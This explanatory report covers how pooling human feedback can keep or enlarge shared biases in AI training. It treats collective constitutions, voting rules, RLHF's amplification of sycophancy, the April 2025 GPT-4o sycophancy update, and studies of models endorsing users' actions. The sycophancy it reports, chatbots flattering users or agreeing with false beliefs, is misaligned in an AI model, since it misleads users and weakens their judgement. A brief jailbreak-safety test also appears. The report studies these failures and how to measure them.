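Models trained on one group's labels did not reliably predict that group best. A model trained on non-white reviewers' labels scored 55.6% on other labels from non-white reviewers, while one trained on white reviewers' labels scored 58.4%. Guessing would score about 50%. When Lerner and colleagues combined the different groups' models, giving each one vote, the combination was significantly more accurate than a single model for 9 of 24 combinations of gender, race, age and party, and significantly less accurate for none. Equal weighting may not explain the improvement, since combining several models often improves accuracy anyway. The models also learned from people's guesses about what the average American would say, because too few labels gave people's own opinions.

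### Principles written by the public

A developer can also ask people for general rules instead of ratings. In constitutional AI, a written list of principles, called a constitution, replaces much of the human rating. The model being trained revises its answers to fit the principles, and a language model uses the same principles to choose between answers for further training.

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked the public to supply the principles. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how they recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population in age, gender, income and region. (The survey company's tools did not cover race.) Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers turned these into a constitution as follows:

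1. They removed duplicate, irrelevant, hateful and unintelligible statements, which left 275.
2. Software sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. Each statement's score was the estimated share of one group that agreed with it, multiplied by the share of the other.
3. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723.
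4. They merged similar statements and reworded each one as an instruction beginning "Choose the response that".

Multiplying the two groups' shares of support protects the smaller group. A statement with 90% support in both groups scores 0.81 and passes, while one with 100% support in one group and 60% in the other scores 0.60 and fails, however large the first group is. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. That is only partly true for these two groups, but they were clusters of people who voted similarly, not communities, so a minority spread across both could still be outvoted. If a minority made up 10% of each cluster and all its members rejected a statement that everyone else accepted, the statement would score 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and enter the constitution.

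Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's. They then tested both on a benchmark of questions that the given text can't settle, to see whether the models relied on stereotypes instead. The model trained on the public constitution had lower bias scores on all nine social dimensions, with a comparatively large difference for disability. The two models did equally well in language and mathematics.

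The models differed only in their constitutions, so the constitution very probably caused the lower scores, but that doesn't show that public participation did. Only about half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more weight on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. It also mostly described good behavior, while Anthropic's concentrated on what to avoid and repeated some ideas. A few employees might have got the same result if told to write a concise constitution that emphasized impartiality and described good behavior. The nine scores also come from a single pair of models, so they are not nine separate confirmations.

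To separate the two explanations, someone would have to rewrite the public's ideas in Anthropic's style and Anthropic's ideas in the public's style, then train a model on each original and each rewrite. Wording could matter, since *C3AI* (2025) cites earlier evidence that specific principles control finer details of behavior than general ones. It also notes that nobody had examined how closely the public's model followed any particular principle.

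Sana and colleagues later used the public's principles as a yardstick, without testing what made them effective. OpenAI reports in *Collective alignment* (2025) that it surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide about its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Respondents largely agreed with it, and OpenAI made some changes where they didn't. The survey doesn't show whether public input makes a model less biased.

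### Borrowing rules from voting theory

Once a developer has a varied pool, the way of combining its judgements can matter as much as its membership. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that developers should take these methods from social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. They give an example in which 23 people rank three options, which could be three chatbot answers:

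| Number of people | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

If a first place earns two points and a second place one, C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. If the answer with the fewest first places drops out and its supporters' next choices count instead, C drops out and A beats B by 12 to 11. In direct contests, one majority prefers A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A. Ignoring the narrowest of these three results breaks the cycle and makes B the winner.

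All three rules are reasonable, and people's opinions were the same under each. A developer who doesn't consciously choose a rule still uses one. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) show in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, in an idealized case, ordinary reward-model training ranks answers in much the same way as the points rule. Conitzer and colleagues propose that developers choose the rule explicitly. Several people would rank each set of answers, and the chosen rule would combine their rankings before training.

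Voting theory also helps reveal faults that are easy to miss. Suppose 52% of people prefer a blunt answer and 48% prefer a gentle one. If the chatbot produces two nearly identical blunt answers, their supporters may split 26% to 26%, and the gentle answer would then win if only first choices were counted. Chatbots often produce near-copies, so this could happen frequently.

Another fault of averaging is that people can sway the result by exaggerating. If two reviewers score an answer 6 and a third honestly scores it 3, the average is 5. By reporting 0 instead, the third reviewer can lower the average to 4, but the median stays at 6. Using the median therefore protects against manipulation, but it can also prevent a minority's scores from affecting the result. In the headache example, the median score for the short answer is 9, and it would still be 9 if the ten people with kidney disease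 had given it zero.

Another approach is to divide influence among groups over many decisions. *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) describes a case where half the annotators always prefer the most concise response, a third the most detailed and a sixth the most cautious. Choosing the most popular response each time satisfies the same half on every prompt. Out of every six prompts, a proportional rule would follow the first group on roughly three, the second on two and the third on one. This seems fair for matters of style, but it would be a poor way to decide which medicine is safe.

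Some aggregation rules need more information than developers usually collect. If one answer is worth 2 to everybody and another is worth 3 to half of the people and 1 to the rest, both average 2, but a rule that prioritizes the worst-off selects the first. Halpern and colleagues explain that asking each person to choose once between two answers doesn't provide enough information for such a rule, because the choices can split evenly whether people barely care or have strong opposing preferences. Under some conditions, two comparisons from each person are enough.

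None of these methods corrects an error that everyone makes. Social choice theorists normally require that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the combined ranking must place the preferred answer higher, even when it is false.

### What demographic categories miss

Recruiting by demographic quota depends on a link between people's judgements and their age, gender or ethnicity, but that link is often weak. In the harm ratings that Li and colleagues collected, such traits explained at most 7% of the variation. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), differences between the tweets accounted for 92% of the variation in whether people labeled them as sexist, leaving 8% for demographics and everything else combined.

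*Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which grouping annotators by a single trait helped a model no more than grouping them at random. In the paper's own results, however, combinations of traits did help predict people's labels. Some of the earlier evidence for such gains is weak because, as *Beyond Demographics* (2025) notes, some studies never checked whether demographic data did better than telling the model which individual was rating.

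A trait that poorly predicts individual ratings can still shift the average. Suppose two groups' average harm ratings differ by 10 points out of 100, while ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 25. In a pool with equal numbers from both, group membership explains only about 4% of the variation. But if the second group's share of the pool falls from half to 10%, the average shifts by 4 points, and adding more reviewers in the same proportions won't correct it. In the tweet data, too, the odds of labeling a tweet sexist were 5.5 times as high for Black annotators as for white annotators, even though annotators' traits explained only a small share of the overall variation.

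Weak prediction is a bigger problem for proposals to simulate the missing people. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that a model could predict how people with given characteristics would rate an answer, then combine these predictions across an artificial population that matches the real one. If those characteristics are poor predictors of people's views, the simulated minority's ratings will leave out much of what its real members would have contributed.

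For many tasks, it makes more sense to recruit people by relevant knowledge or experience, such as speaking a dialect or having kidney disease. A quota for ethnicity or age might bring in such people, but only by chance.

### Representative prejudice and the choice of weights

A perfectly representative pool has, on average, the same biases as the population it represents. If most of the public believes something false about a medicine or an ethnic group, so will most of the pool. For factual questions, representativeness can even increase bias. A representative sample of restaurant customers would contain very few cooks, and its average estimate would be almost 90 calories too low.

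The test by Sana and colleagues could not have detected this kind of error, because they scored the model against principles that also came from the US public. If US adults share a prejudice, the panel and the principles may both reflect it, and the model would score well for reproducing it.

Choosing whose feedback to collect and how to weight it is a moral decision when there is no fact to check. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) points out that the designers of a public process make such decisions before any member of the public takes part. To keep disagreement visible, the paper proposes that a national AI constitution mark each provision as settled, contested or deliberately left open, and that contested provisions include the minority's wording with the same standing as the main text. A disagreement would count as contested only if it persists after informed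 discussion, is held by a group and not just by individuals, and concerns values. Factual disputes that evidence could settle would not qualify, which should stop common misconceptions from being protected as minority views.

Beltoft and colleagues tested the process in a simulation with 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50, half of whom were developers. In at least 95% of runs, harmful provisions made up at most a tenth of the constitution, even when 55% of the citizens were trying to insert them. This result depended heavily on the assumption that all the developers were honest. When developers held a quarter of the seats or fewer and at least three quarters of the citizens had bad intentions, the typical constitution consisted almost entirely of harmful provisions. They also assumed that each honest member independently recognizes harm 85% of the time, so the simulation excludes any prejudice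 that most honest members share.

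## How training on pooled feedback can enlarge a shared preference

Averaging leaves a shared bias unchanged, but training a chatbot on reviewers' choices can enlarge it, because the developer adjusts the chatbot to produce more of whatever the reviewers preferred. If 60% of reviewers prefer an answer that agrees with a user's mistake, the trained chatbot may give that kind of answer far more than 60% of the time.

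### From choices to scores

Training on human choices starts with a prompt, two answers and a reviewer who picks the better one. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study prompts in which the user has already suggested an answer. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." One reply says this is basically right, and another explains that muscle can't turn into fat.

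From many such choices, the developer trains the reward model, which gives every answer a score. The Bradley–Terry formula connects scores to choices:

probability that a reviewer prefers A to B = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

Here e is about 2.718. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. Equal scores predict a 50% chance, a lead of 1 point predicts 73%, and a lead of 2 points predicts 88%. The lead equals the natural logarithm of the odds. If 60% of reviewers prefer the agreeing answer, the odds are 1.5 to 1, so its lead is ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

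Training adjusts the scores to make the reviewers' actual choices as probable as possible. Suppose 60 of 100 reviewers chose the agreeing answer. If the model predicts that choice with probability p, the log probability of all 100 choices is 60 ln p + 40 ln(1 − p). This is −69.3 when p is 0.5, −67.3 when p is 0.6 and −69.6 when p is 0.7. The best prediction is 60%, whether or not muscle turns into fat, because the formula depends only on which answers the reviewers chose.

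### Why more choices don't correct the preference

The estimate of 60% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points with 100 choices and about 0.05 points with a million. The extra choices make the estimate more precise but don't change the reviewers' preference.

Shapira and colleagues prove an exact version of this. They assume unlimited data, a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score, and choices that follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Under these assumptions, the reward model scores agreeing answers above correcting ones by an average margin equal to the average log-odds with which reviewers prefer agreement. Real reward models learn from limited data and can add errors of their own. If reviewers randomly change their minds from day to day, the share who prefer agreement moves closer to 50%, but this won't reverse a preference for agreement.

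Because the formula uses log-odds, a few lopsided comparisons can outweigh many close ones. Suppose nine tenths of the agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other tenth are so badly written that they win only 1% of the time. Reviewers choose agreement in 54% of comparisons overall. But the average lead is 0.9 × 0.41 + 0.1 × (−4.60), or about −0.09, so the reward model scores agreement slightly lower on average. A developer therefore can't tell from agreement's overall win rate alone whether the model scores it higher or lower on average.

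Reviewers may favor agreement because they share the user's misconception, or because they know better but find the supportive answer kinder. Shapira and colleagues cite Sharma and colleagues, who found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness.

A politically balanced pool doesn't cancel a shared preference for agreement. Suppose half the users say that a tax cut helped the economy and half say that it didn't. Reviewers who like agreement will reward whichever answer matches the user's view. The preferred answers will look evenly split across the dataset, but the reward model will have learned to give higher scores to answers that agree with the user.

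### One reward model for several groups

So far, the reviewers have differed only by chance. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, ask what a reward model learns when groups of reviewers want different things and the training data doesn't include who made each choice. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that influenced a choice but isn't in the training data, such as the reviewer's identity or instructions.

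If reviewers compare every pair of answers equally often, the reward model provably ranks answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the share of reviewers who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. This gives the same ranking as the points rule from voting theory described earlier.

Their main example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather see other content than information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This slightly improves the answers for most users, but low-income students lose information that could decide whether they can afford college.

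Suppose 80% of the users have high incomes and find reading about the grant a small nuisance, worth −1. If reading about it is worth 20 to each of the others, mentioning the grant has an average value of 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2, so the chatbot should mention it if the goal is the greatest average benefit. But if it is worth only 2 to them, the average is −0.4 and the chatbot should leave it out. The users' choices are the same in both cases, with 80% against and 20% in favor. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can always recover the order of average benefits from choices alone, even with an unlimited number of them.

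The ranking matches average benefit if individual benefits vary around the average in the same random way for every answer. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet this condition because the benefit of hearing about the grant varies much more between users than the benefit of ordinary advice.

A reward model can rank one answer above another that most reviewers prefer. Suppose 55% of reviewers rank three answers A, B, C, another 40% rank them B, C, A, and the last 5% rank them C, B, A. Answer A wins 55% of its comparisons with each of the others, so its average is 55%. Answer B wins 45% against A and 95% against C, for an average of 70%. A reward model that ranks answers by these averages puts B first, although most reviewers prefer A to B. If the developer had left out C, which only 5% of reviewers put first, A would have ranked above B.

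Siththaranjan and colleagues also propose a way to detect hidden context. Their reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one, and the range widens where reviewers' choices conflict. They tested it on a dataset from Anthropic in which reviewers had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. Differences between the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model trained on the helpfulness half, 77% when it trained on the harmlessness half, and 53% when it trained on both. The drop revealed that the combined choices followed more than one standard, even though the training data did not include this information.

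The ranges also helped with safety. The researchers collected pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. In each pair, one reply was safe and the other did what the prompt asked. An ordinary reward model trained on both halves scored the harmful reply higher in 25.1% of pairs. One version of the new model, using the bottom of each reply's range as its score, did so in 13.4%. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness questions was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

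This method finds conflicts between groups, so it can't find an error that every group makes. If all the reviewers believed that muscle turns into fat, their choices would agree, so the range would be narrow and the model would appear to have no problem.

### How optimization enlarges a preference

Once the reward model is ready, the developer adjusts the chatbot to earn higher scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the way it answered before. In an idealized version of this training, each answer's new probability is proportional to:

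old probability × e^(pressure × score)

Pressure here means how strongly the training favors high scores over staying close to the original chatbot.

Suppose a chatbot agrees with the user about muscle and fat 30% of the time before training and corrects the user the other 70%. If 60% of reviewers prefer agreement, each agreeing answer has a lead of ln 1.5. At a pressure of 1, agreeing answers get a weight of 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45 and correcting answers keep their weight of 0.7, so the chatbot now agrees 0.45/1.15, or 39%, of the time. Each further unit of pressure multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5.

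| Pressure | Chatbot agrees, if 60% of reviewers prefer agreement | Chatbot agrees, if 60% prefer correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 39% | 22% |
| 2 | 49% | 16% |
| 5 | 76% | 5% |
| 10 | 96% | under 1% |

At a pressure of 10, the chatbot repeats the user's mistake 96% of the time, although four out of ten reviewers preferred the correction. A majority vote of a large crowd also turns 60% support into near certainty, but here the training pressure causes the increase, and a developer could get the same result with a small crowd. The last column shows that training also enlarges a preference for the truth, which is why it often improves chatbots.

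Shapira and colleagues give an exact condition for agreement to grow:

change in the share of agreement = covariance of agreement and e^(pressure × score) / average of e^(pressure × score)

The covariance is positive if the original chatbot's agreeing answers tend to have larger weights than its other answers. In the example, at a pressure of 1, the covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × (1.5 − 1) = 0.105. Dividing this by the average weight of 1.15 gives 0.09, the rise from 30% to 39%.

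The product 0.3 × 0.7 is large because the original chatbot gave each answer fairly often. If it had agreed only 0.1% of the time, a pressure of 1 would have raised that to 0.15%, and a pressure of 10 to about 5%. Training therefore has less effect on mistakes a chatbot almost never makes.

Agreement grows under light pressure if agreeing answers score higher on average, but the few best answers matter more as the pressure increases. Suppose the original chatbot agrees half of the time and every agreeing answer scores 1. Nine out of ten corrections are clumsy and score 0, while the tenth is excellent and scores 3. Corrections average only 0.3, so a pressure of 0.5 raises agreement to 55%. A pressure of 2 lowers it to 15% because the excellent corrections outweigh all the other answers. The reverse can also happen if a few unusually charming answers that agree with the user score higher than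 any correction.

### Testing reward models on mistaken users

Shapira and colleagues tested how often this condition holds in practice, using factual questions accompanied by a user's belief or a challenge such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers that supported the user and 64 that stuck to the facts. They scored the answers with three public reward models trained on human comparisons.

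The supportive answers had the higher average score for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The rate was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user had challenged the chatbot's first answer. The factual answers scored higher for most prompts, so training a chatbot to maximize these scores would have reduced its agreement with users.

The 30–40% figure is a rough estimate. The supportive answers came from a different instruction, so they may also have been warmer or more confident, and the researchers didn't adjust for tone or length. Not every prompt contained a false belief, since the user suggests the correct answer in one template and one question asks for the chatbot's favorite color. The largest of the three reward models had about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and AI companies often use much larger models.

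The researchers then tested whether the scores predict the effects of optimization. They used best-of-N, in which a chatbot writes N answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. If each answer has a 30% chance of agreeing and agreement always scores higher, the chance that the chosen answer agrees is 1 − 0.7^N, or 76% when N is 4. If correction always scores higher, that chance is 0.3^N, or less than 1% when N is 4.

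Real scores are less clear-cut, but the test came out as expected. Choosing from more answers made the chatbot agree more often on prompts where the reward model had favored agreement, and less often on prompts where it had favored correction. Some match was likely because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the answers. But the result does more than repeat the first measurement, because the reward model sorted the prompts using answers written to order and then picked from answers that another chatbot wrote freely. In a looser comparison, a public chatbot with reward training agreed with users more often than the version it had started from.

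### A penalty for agreeing with false beliefs

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a user's false belief. In the muscle example, the right penalty is 0.41, which exactly cancels the agreeing answer's lead. The chatbot then agrees 30% of the time, as it did before training, however strong the training pressure. They prove that, of all the chatbots that agree no more often than the original did, this one is closest to what ordinary training would have produced.

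Returning agreement to 30% keeps sycophancy from growing but doesn't remove the sycophancy the original chatbot already had. Setting a separate penalty for each question would also be impractical, so a developer would probably use one penalty for all of them. Average agreement would then hold steady, but agreement would still rise on some questions and fall on others.

A more serious difficulty is that the developer needs a program that recognizes when a user's belief is false and when an answer agrees with it. Users often imply a belief without stating it, and a polite answer can be neither neutral nor a clear endorsement. A chatbot trained against such a program may also learn wordings that the program misses. The researchers have not tested their penalty, though they cite an experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy with a similar one. It isn't yet known how much of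 the ordinary benefit of training would remain with the penalty.

More feedback of the same kind could not supply this correction, which depends on known answers, as it did for the blood-cell images.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI has published an unusually detailed account of one such failure. On April 24, 2025, it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

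The update combined the signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks with better use of memory, fresher data and other changes. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

A modest change in weights could do this, as an invented example shows. Suppose honest answers score 1 point higher than flattering ones on the main signal, and flattering answers score 3 points higher on clicks. If clicks count for 20% of the total, honest answers lead by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. If clicks count for 30%, flattering answers lead by 0.2 points, and training pushes the chatbot toward flattery.

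OpenAI's pre-launch checks didn't stop the update. Its automated tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and didn't mention sycophancy. No pre-launch test specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because of the users' positive response, and later called this "the wrong call".

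The trial with users was poorly suited to catching this fault. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between answers and how much people used the chatbot. The training had rewarded some of the same clicks, so a model that had become better at pleasing users would do well in the trial. A larger trial would have given OpenAI more confidence in the same misleading result. The few expert testers had less data, but they were judging whether the model behaved as the company intended.

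OpenAI completed the release on April 25 and could see by Sunday, April 27, that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025) and promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It later said it would add tests for sycophancy and allow concerns about behavior to block a launch even when user trials looked good.

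There is limited evidence for the common view that the thumbs-up button caused this episode. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that removed one change at a time. It also said memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. Thumbs-up clicks probably contributed, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

### Advice about personal conflicts

Agreement is especially hard to check in personal advice, because there is often no fact to look up. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., *Science*, March 2026) compared how often people and 11 language models endorsed what advice seekers had done or planned to do.

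The paper's best-known finding is that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, a figure given in percentage points. On general requests for advice, humans endorsed the action 39% of the time and the models about 87% of the time on average, a gap of 48 points. The models' rate was more than twice the human rate, whereas a relative increase of 49% would have made it only 58%.

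The 49 appears to be the average of three results: 48, 51 and 47. The 51 comes from posts on a Reddit forum where readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong. Models sided with the writer 51% of the time, and the human rate was zero because the researchers picked only such posts. The 47 is the rate at which models endorsed statements about harmful acts, such as forging a signature. It has no human answers for comparison, so the 48 is the most informative of the three.

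The size of that gap depends on which answers are counted. The percentages leave out answers that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the action. According to the full counts in the preprint of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, these made up 68% of the human answers and between 57% and 86% of each model's. Among all answers, models explicitly endorsed the action about 25% of the time and people about 12%. That is still twice as often, but the gap shrinks to 13 points. The researchers ran these tests between March and August 2025, on models that companies have since replaced.

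Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants talked to a chatbot about a real conflict from their past. The researchers had told the chatbot to treat some participants' behavior as justified and others' as unjustified. Afterwards, the first group rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologize or make amends. In the experiments with written scenarios, participants wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. Half of those who had read a sycophantic answer apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

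People still rated the sycophantic answers higher in quality, and in the live conversations they also rated themselves 13% more likely to use the chatbot again for similar questions.

The comparison version told people they were wrong, so the experiments can't separate the effect of flattery from the effect of criticism. The real conflicts were also ambiguous, and some participants may have had good reason to feel they were right. The ratings are still a worrying source of training data. People gave them at the end of the conversation, before they could see how the advice affected their relationships, and the other person in each conflict gave no rating.

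### Who leaves ratings

Paid annotators judge whatever answers the developer assigns, whereas a thumbs-up comes from someone who chose to ask the question, keep using the chatbot and click. Each of these choices affects which ratings enter the pool.

People who suggest an answer in their question usually believe it or lean toward it. When they rate the reply, most of the ratings for that question come from people who share the belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models will be more sycophantic when people rate answers to their own questions than when independent reviewers rate them. They haven't tested this, but it suggests the simple precaution of having someone else rate a sample of the same answers.

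People who dislike a chatbot's manner can also leave. Suppose half the users of an agreeable chatbot like agreement and the other half prefer to be corrected. If 90% of the first group and 80% of the second stay each month, 53% of the first and 26% of the second remain after six months, so two thirds of the remaining users like agreement. The average rating would rise even though nobody had changed their mind and the chatbot hadn't improved. The participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments only said what they would do, so the real effect may be smaller than their answers suggest.

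Finally, most people who read an answer probably don't rate it. OpenAI's account doesn't say who clicks, or how they differ from other users. People with a strong reaction are presumably more likely to click than people with a mild one, and this can push the result either way. Suppose 1,000 people get an answer that repeats their own mistake, and 900 are pleased while 100 notice the error:

| Who clicks | Thumbs up | Thumbs down | Approval |
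|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| 5% of the pleased, 20% of those who notice | 45 | 20 | 69% |
| 5% of the pleased, 1% of those who notice | 45 | 1 | 98% |

In the second case, annoyed users make the answer look worse than a full survey would, which happens to help here. In the third, those who noticed the error have mostly stopped using the chatbot. Ten times as many users would produce ten times as many clicks but the same percentages. To correct for this, a developer would have to find out how likely each kind of person is to click, for example by asking a random sample of users for a rating and following up with those who don't respond.

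### Using feedback to find faults

User feedback probably contributed to the fault in GPT-4o when OpenAI used such feedback as a training target, but it also helped to reveal the fault. OpenAI spent the two days after the release watching early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, before it decided to act.

Whether a minority's feedback changes an answer depends on how the developer uses it. Suppose 10,000 people rate an answer that recommends ibuprofen without mentioning kidney disease. All but ten give it a thumbs-up, and the ten explain that it could have injured them. If the developer trains on the ratings, the chatbot will give the answer more often, because 99.9% of raters approved it. But if the developer reads the ten complaints and asks a pharmacist about them, one correct complaint is enough to change the answer.

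Fault reports can therefore reveal an error that most people share, which an average of ratings cannot do. This requires at least one person to notice the error and a way to check it that doesn't depend on how popular the answer is. A developer who only counts complaints is in effect taking a vote, and people also complain about correct answers they dislike.

Users also found the fault in Perspective described earlier, in which the model flagged harmless comments containing identity terms. The company's own check of the labels had missed it.

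These two cases show that users can find biases that a company's own checks missed. They don't show how often this happens, because faults that nobody reports don't become known cases. Some faults are especially likely to go unreported. A low-income student who has never heard of the Pell Grant can't complain that the chatbot left it out. People may also fail to notice a bias in their own favor. In the live conversations Cheng and colleagues studied, about 7% of people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot called it objective or unbiased without being asked. About 8% of those who talked to the critical one did the same, a difference that could easily have been chance.

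### When the chatbot's bias returns to people

A system that has enlarged a shared bias can also pass that bias back to the people whose judgements will train the next system. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 people. In these experiments, AI systems amplified biases in human judgements, and people who interacted with those systems became more biased themselves, often without realizing it. The effect was significantly larger than when people interacted with one another.

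The first half of the loop doesn't require a reward model. Suppose 55% of reviewers label an ambiguous face "sad" and 45% label it "happy". A program that always gives the most likely label will call every such face sad. This increases the lean toward "sad" from 5 percentage points above an even split to 50.

The second half of the loop depends on how far people move toward the program's answers. Suppose people are off by 3 points, a program trained on their judgements doubles the error to 6, and people then move a fifth of the way toward the program. Their error becomes 3.6 points. If a new program is trained on the new judgements each round and the same thing happens, their error reaches about 7.5 points after five rounds. Adding reviewers wouldn't help in any of those rounds, because they would all have been using the same program. If people instead moved a fifth of the way toward a perfectly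 accurate program each round, their error would fall to about 1 point after five rounds. These figures are only illustrative, and a real loop would eventually level off.

The experiments suggest that AI can influence people's judgements in either direction. The Debrief reports that interacting with accurate AI systems improved participants' judgements, and that participants were less influenced when they thought the answers came from another person. The researchers attribute this difference to a general expectation that AI is more accurate.

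Cheng and colleagues got a different result when they varied the supposed source of advice about personal conflicts. Participants trusted the advice less when they thought an AI had written it, but it affected their judgement of the conflict about as much as when they thought a person had. The tasks differ, and people may expect a computer to be good at judging images but not quarrels. Labelling personal advice as AI-generated may therefore do little to stop the loop.

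When a developer collects new feedback from people who already use the chatbot, some of their opinions will probably repeat its errors. To guard against this, the developer can ask people for their own judgement before showing them the chatbot's answer. The developer can also keep judgements from before the chatbot was in use, to detect any later drift toward its answers.

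## How to measure whether aggregation reduced a bias

A developer who suspects that reviewers share a bias can test whether pooling their judgements reduces it. The test requires a reference standard and a set of items that several reviewers have each judged independently.

### Comparing panels of different sizes

The test goes like this:

1. Choose items that resemble the real work, and settle the reference answers before looking at anyone's judgements.
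2. Have every reviewer judge every item alone.
3. Draw many random panels of one, three, five and more reviewers, and pool each panel's judgements by the rule the finished system will use.
4. For each panel size, calculate the average signed error, which is the pooled judgement minus the reference answer, with its plus or minus sign. Do this separately for each kind of item.
5. Calculate the spread, which is how much the pooled judgement of the same item varies from panel to panel.
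6. Plot signed error and spread against panel size on separate charts.

As panels grow, the signed error moves toward zero if pooling reduces the bias, but stays the same while the spread falls if pooling reduces only noise.

In the invented results below, reviewers score comments for toxicity from 0 to 100. A fifth of the comments are in a dialect that reviewers score 10 points too high on average. A single reviewer's random error has a standard deviation of 20 points.

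| Panel size | Signed error, dialect comments | Signed error, other comments | Spread | Scores within 15 points of the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10 | 0 | 20 | 54% |
| 5 | +10 | 0 | 8.9 | 87% |
| 25 | +10 | 0 | 4 | 98% |

Accuracy, in the last column, improves greatly, but the gap between the two kinds of comment stays at 10 points. The signed error over all comments is only +2 because most of them aren't in the dialect, so a developer who didn't separate the two kinds could easily miss the problem.

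Majority votes need testing with several numbers of reviewers, because the gap between how often two groups' comments are flagged can grow and then shrink as reviewers are added. For example, if each reviewer independently flags 30% of one group's harmless comments and 45% of another's, the gap is 15 percentage points for one reviewer, 28 for a majority of nine, 29 for a majority of 25 and 16 for a majority of 101. Singer and colleagues prove that the gap in flag rates approaches the gap in the true labels if enough reviewers are reliable, but their limit for small crowds allows the gap to grow first. A developer who compared only one reviewer with nine would conclude that voting increases this bias, while one who compared only 25 with 101 would conclude that voting reduces it.

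The pool has to be much larger than the panels. With only 30 reviewers, any two panels of 25 share at least 20 members, and the spread in the example would be about 1.7 instead of 4.

The test also needs enough comments, because extra reviewers can't make up for having too few. If the shared error on dialect comments has a standard deviation of 15 points across comments, a test with 20 such comments can estimate the average error only to within about 7 points either way. With 200 comments, the margin is about 2 points.

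### Separating bias, information and noise

Signed error is harder to interpret when people give probabilities, because a forecast of 30% is never exactly right about a single event. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) proposes a model that splits forecasting error into three parts. In its example, forecasters state the probability that a fair coin will land heads on both of two tosses. Without further information, the correct answer is 25%.

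Suppose forecasters estimate the chance that two tosses of a fair coin both land heads. One forecaster learns the result of the first toss and says 50% after heads and 0% after tails, so these answers vary because the forecaster has information. Another hears about an unrelated toss, mistakes it for the first one, and also says 50% or 0%. This variation is noise because it has no connection with the result. A third wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time and always says 36% (0.6 × 0.6), which is bias.

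For real events, the model imagines adding up everything that bears on the outcome. The event happens if the total is above zero. Each forecaster has a personal version of the total, which leaves out some relevant facts and includes some irrelevant ones. Then:

bias = average of the forecaster's total − average of the true total

information = covariance of the forecaster's total and the true total

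noise = variance of the forecaster's total − information

Nobody can observe these totals, so a computer finds the values that best explain a large set of forecasts and outcomes. One event isn't enough, because a single bad forecast could come from any of the three. The model assumes that forecasters don't know about their own bias and noise, since they would otherwise correct for them. It describes the average member of a group, not particular people.

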